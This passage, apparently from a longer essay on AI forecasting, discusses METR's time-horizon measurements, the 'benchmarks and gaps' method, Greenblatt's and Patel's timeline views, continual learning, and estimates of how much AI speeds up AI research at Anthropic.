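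A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task. An employee who already knows the project would often be much faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

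METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had at the time. To locate the point of 50% success, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Suppose a suite's five hardest tasks take about 20 hours each, and β is 1. Judged on those five alone, a model that solves three has a time horizon of 30 hours, and solving one more would raise it to 80 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

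On 20 November METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

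This second-hand figure is at least consistent with older ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Astra's reported forty hours is about 22 times as long, or 4.4 doublings. Astra came out about 17 months after o3, so the time horizon doubled every 3.8 months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 had averaged about seven months.

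The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that the faster pace would last only until 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would use a sizable share of companies' computing power and become harder to expand. Growing tenfold in a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the new figure shows no slowdown yet.

### Adding time for what a benchmark leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of METR's tasks would not give a date for AGI. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can infer almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are so unlike real work. They involve no colleagues or competitors, mistakes seldom have consequences, and the worker rarely has to conserve resources. He also objects that the sample of people METR timed was very small and biased. METR admits that its tasks are unrealistic. Its *How Does Time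 Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

Forecasters can try to allow for such differences explicitly. The AI Futures Project did so in one of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, using a method known as "benchmarks and gaps":

1. Choose a benchmark that resembles the work in question, such as RE-Bench for AI research.
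2. Extrapolate the trend to find when AI will saturate it.
3. List what a system with that score would still be unable to do, such as working in a huge codebase, managing without automatic feedback or doing the job cheaply enough.
4. Estimate how long each gap will take to close, and add this time to the date of saturation.

This turns the complaint that "benchmarks aren't real work" into an estimate, in months, that people can debate. Both sides can use it. A sceptic can accept that AI will soon saturate every programming test and still have a long timeline, by naming a gap they expect to take 20 years to close.

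When researchers must close several gaps one after another, the median total time can be much longer than the sum of the medians, because each gap adds another chance of a long delay. Suppose there are three gaps, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking three years. The median for each gap is six months, so the medians add up to 18 months. But the chance that all three are quick is only 0.6³, or 22%. The chance that at most one is slow is 65%, so the median total is 48 months (6 + 6 + 36).

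Other errors make the total too large, such as ignoring that researchers work on several gaps at once, that one advance may close two of them, and that AI may speed up the work on all of them. A forecaster may also make the total too small by leaving out the gap that matters most because nobody has noticed it yet.

Recent data from OpenAI and Google gives some idea of how large the gap is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses figures the companies published on how often AI succeeds at their staff's real tasks. AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. He then estimated METR-style time horizons for the same models from their general capability scores,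 which came out 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If the time horizon on real work grows as fast as METR's measure, doubling every 3.6 months, it is about a year and a half behind. Naam thinks it grows much more slowly, and he reports that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If the time horizon on real work doubled every 7.2 months instead, the gap would grow more than threefold each year, and the lag would not be a fixed number of months.

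Early in 2026 Greenblatt thought the gap was smaller than Naam's figure. He thought AI's time horizon on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies was shorter than on METR's suite by a factor of only two or three, and that the difference was not growing rapidly. They may disagree partly because Greenblatt was discussing 50% success and Naam 80%. Part of Naam's gap also comes from how people time the tasks, because an expert in the exact area may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the professionals METR paid. And as AI improves, employees may give it harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Measuring unaided success on a fixed sample of real research tasks would avoid that problem, and a steady rise in that measure would be a much better reason to shorten a timeline than another record on METR's chart.

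### Greenblatt's update

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt describes how one set of results led him to nearly double his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. By Bayes' rule, an update of this size requires evidence just over twice as likely if full automation arrives by then as if it doesn't.

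He had expected AI to progress a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. Then Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat his expectations. He gave this little weight at first, because some models are bound to be better than expected, but soon afterwards Opus 4.6 did too.

Greenblatt was more surprised by how well AI did on software projects that are easy and cheap to check and don't require new ideas. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now put it at around 20 times and thought more than 100 times was plausible. Almost entirely by itself, Claude had written a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Greenblatt also gave AI agents two projects of his own, each of which he thought would take three to 30 person-years. After he had spent an hour or two writing instructions, the agents did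 what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each. On one project, they matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, though their version had bugs and missing features.

Agents can do this because they can check their own work. An agent writes tests, runs its program, sees what fails and tries again. It may make poor decisions, but the tests catch many of the resulting errors, and it can keep working for as long as someone pays for the computing. Once an agent can notice and repair most of its mistakes, a project twice as long is not much harder for it. Greenblatt therefore expected that by the end of 2026 the time horizon on such projects would reach years or even decades at 50% success, but only hours or days at 90%.

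Most AI research isn't like this, because testing an idea may need an expensive training run, and someone has to decide which ideas deserve one. When Greenblatt gave his agents an AI research problem that people had already worked hard on, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by adjusting details. He found their judgement poor in many areas and thought it was improving much more slowly than their other skills, which kept his estimate a little below 30%. He gave early 2031 as his median for when an AI company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

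The post is a good model for other forecasters because Greenblatt separated what surprised him from what he had already expected. For example, he had always expected AI to speed up research as it approached full automation, so he tried not to count that effect twice. He also listed the evidence against his change and said he had moved back towards longer timelines in the week before publishing. His forecast still seems to have been too cautious in one respect. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

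Ajeya Cotra had a similar experience with her predictions for 2026, described in the previous section. The month after she made them, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

### Continual learning

In 2015, the need for labeled data looked like a limit on how far AI could go. Ten years later, some people with longer timelines said the same about the lack of continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, made this argument in June after spending more than 100 hours trying to use language models in his work. He rated their results five out of ten when they tidied transcripts, chose clips and helped write essays, which are short tasks that need only language.

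Patel kept hiring people because they improved. His editors had noticed what his audience liked and learned from many small mistakes, while a model began each session with the same abilities as before. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next student. Even excellent instructions wouldn't let a beginner play Charlie Parker. A model can learn a user's preferences during a session, but it loses them at the end. Summaries help only a little because they leave things out. Claude Code, a programming tool, would undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

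Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He proposed two tests and gave the dates by which he thought each was 50% likely:

- By 2028, AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding missing receipts and emailing people for invoices.
- By 2032, AI can learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

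Patel thought that if a model passed the second test, copies of it could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned, so the model might become superintelligent without any further advance in its design.

Two replies disagreed about how much of an obstacle this was. Kokotajlo's timeline was close to Patel's up to the tax test, but he expected continual learning by the end of 2028. He thought AI would soon be able to do most of the work of AI research, speeding it up so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would come within the same year. He therefore thought automated research was more likely to produce continual learning than to be held up by the lack of it.

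Greenblatt thought people learned on the job mostly by noticing when something had gone well or badly and adjusting, which is similar to reinforcement learning. AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each example, but it was improving at both. He thought other weaknesses mattered more for most useful tasks. For example, models failed at three-hour programming jobs because they became confused, not because they were new to the company. If a machine ever did learn as efficiently as a person, he expected the effect to be sudden. He estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime and that companies would soon train models with 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many.

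Evidence since then is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 improved greatly when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, so some of what looked like an inability to learn was a lack of memory. But Astra only had to remember a game until it ended. In Greenblatt's experiments, agents were still not very good at using advice, and he had to remind them to clean up their code even though he had already instructed them to. The tax test isn't due until 2028. Patel has since reconsidered his timeline, and Zvi lists him among those who shortened theirs after METR's November report.

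Irpan shortened his timeline when the need for labels eased. A forecaster who thinks AI can't become a useful employee until it learns on the job should likewise shorten her timeline a lot once it can learn that way. But this ability may not arrive in a release as clear-cut as GPT-3's. Patel expected companies to sell a partly broken version first, and forecasters could argue for years about whether a model that keeps better notes is learning. A fairer test would pick a job the model hadn't seen before and check whether a copy with six months' experience did it much better than a new copy. Forecasters who agree with Kokotajlo should shorten their timelines less if the experienced copy did, since they already expect continual learning to follow soon after automated research.

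### How much AI speeds up AI research

In 2026 companies published much more than Newman had expected about how far AI was speeding up their research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold that Anthropic has set itself, at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft of its models and to be monitoring everything that AI does in its own development. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check.

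Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Their main evidence was an internal index that, like Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, combines many test scores into one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its gains went from about 15 points a year to about 29. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

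METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the added 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress were only 1.1 times as fast as before, the same 80% share would mean that AI alone had made it 1.08 times as fast.

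Outsiders can't properly check either figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could support several interpretations. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think more spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. He adds that some of the speed-up in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals. A sceptic in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complains that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that people need far more concrete evidence.

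Anthropic's staff feel much more than twice as fast. In informal polls and interviews, those who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. People may well exaggerate, but even an accurate answer would be compatible with METR's estimate. Amdahl's law, which Newman mentioned in his slow scenario, gives the overall speed-up when AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast:

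overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the whole job goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the speed-up would be only 2. If AI could do 90% of the work 12 times as fast, the speed-up would be 5.7. Further speed-up therefore depends mostly on whether AI takes over more kinds of research work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting surprising results. AI also doubled the speed of human researchers in Newman's slow scenario, so we can't tell from a speed-up of two alone whether we are in the slow scenario or the fast one. A rise from two to four within a year would be strong evidence for the fast scenario.

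Tests by outsiders show how much is still missing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR estimates that each further 1% cost roughly $2,500 in labour. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models' apparent gains were noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

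This was a hard test, because people had already found the easy improvements, and the companies' internal models are better than the ones tested. Yet the result is consistent with Greenblatt's experiment and with METR's finding that AI could not design a useful evaluation. In all three cases, AI did the technical work but was weak at deciding what was worth doing. Claude Opus 5's expert-level research taste in the P-Zero Research tests is evidence against this pattern, but only for tasks with checkable answers. If AI began to choose good research directions on open problems, and experts could not tell its choices from a strong colleague's, even forecasters who discount every coding benchmark should shorten their timelines.

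In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's report that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters involved now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance of TED-AI, their version of AGI, before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

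Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one now visible. Such a surprise is a reason to update, but also to check the measurement. Suppose a forecaster thought a real acceleration was 4% likely, and that an investigation would detect one 90% of the time if it existed and mistakenly report one 5% of the time when there was none. After a positive report, her probability should be 43%, because 3.6 in every 100 cases are correct detections and 4.8 are false alarms. METR's report is not the only evidence, so the right probability may be much higher, but a forecaster who can't see the redacted pages should allow for error.

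### What would lengthen a timeline

People on each side have said what would make them expect AGI later. Zvi gives slightly less than a 50% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody tried to slow down and nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. That outcome should lengthen his timeline, and it should lengthen the AI Futures forecasters' timelines by more. A deliberate slowdown would also delay AGI, but it would not show that they had misjudged the technology.

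Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, as companies run short of chips or investors become unwilling to take the risk, and he already saw signs of a memory chip shortage. He has included this slowdown in his timeline, so only an earlier or sharper one should lengthen it. He also stresses the models' poor judgement as an obstacle. He thought unusually large training runs in 2026 might improve it quickly, and a year of bigger models with no better judgement would be evidence against that.

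Newman said that slow and unreliable progress on several of his indicators would be strong evidence that AGI was not close. Weakness in only one or two would be less significant, because AI's speed and breadth of knowledge might compensate. By Naam's argument, the key measure is the length of real tasks that AI completes without help. If that length is still measured in minutes at the end of 2027, forecasts based on METR's trend will look badly wrong.

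Patel summed up his timeline as "this decade or bust". Companies have been increasing the computing power used to train their best models more than fourfold each year, and he doesn't think chips, electricity or the world economy can support that growth beyond about 2030. After that, progress would depend mostly on better methods, and he expects the easy ones to have been found by then. By his reasoning, if AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, forecasters should lower their probability for each of the following years, even if benchmark scores are still rising.
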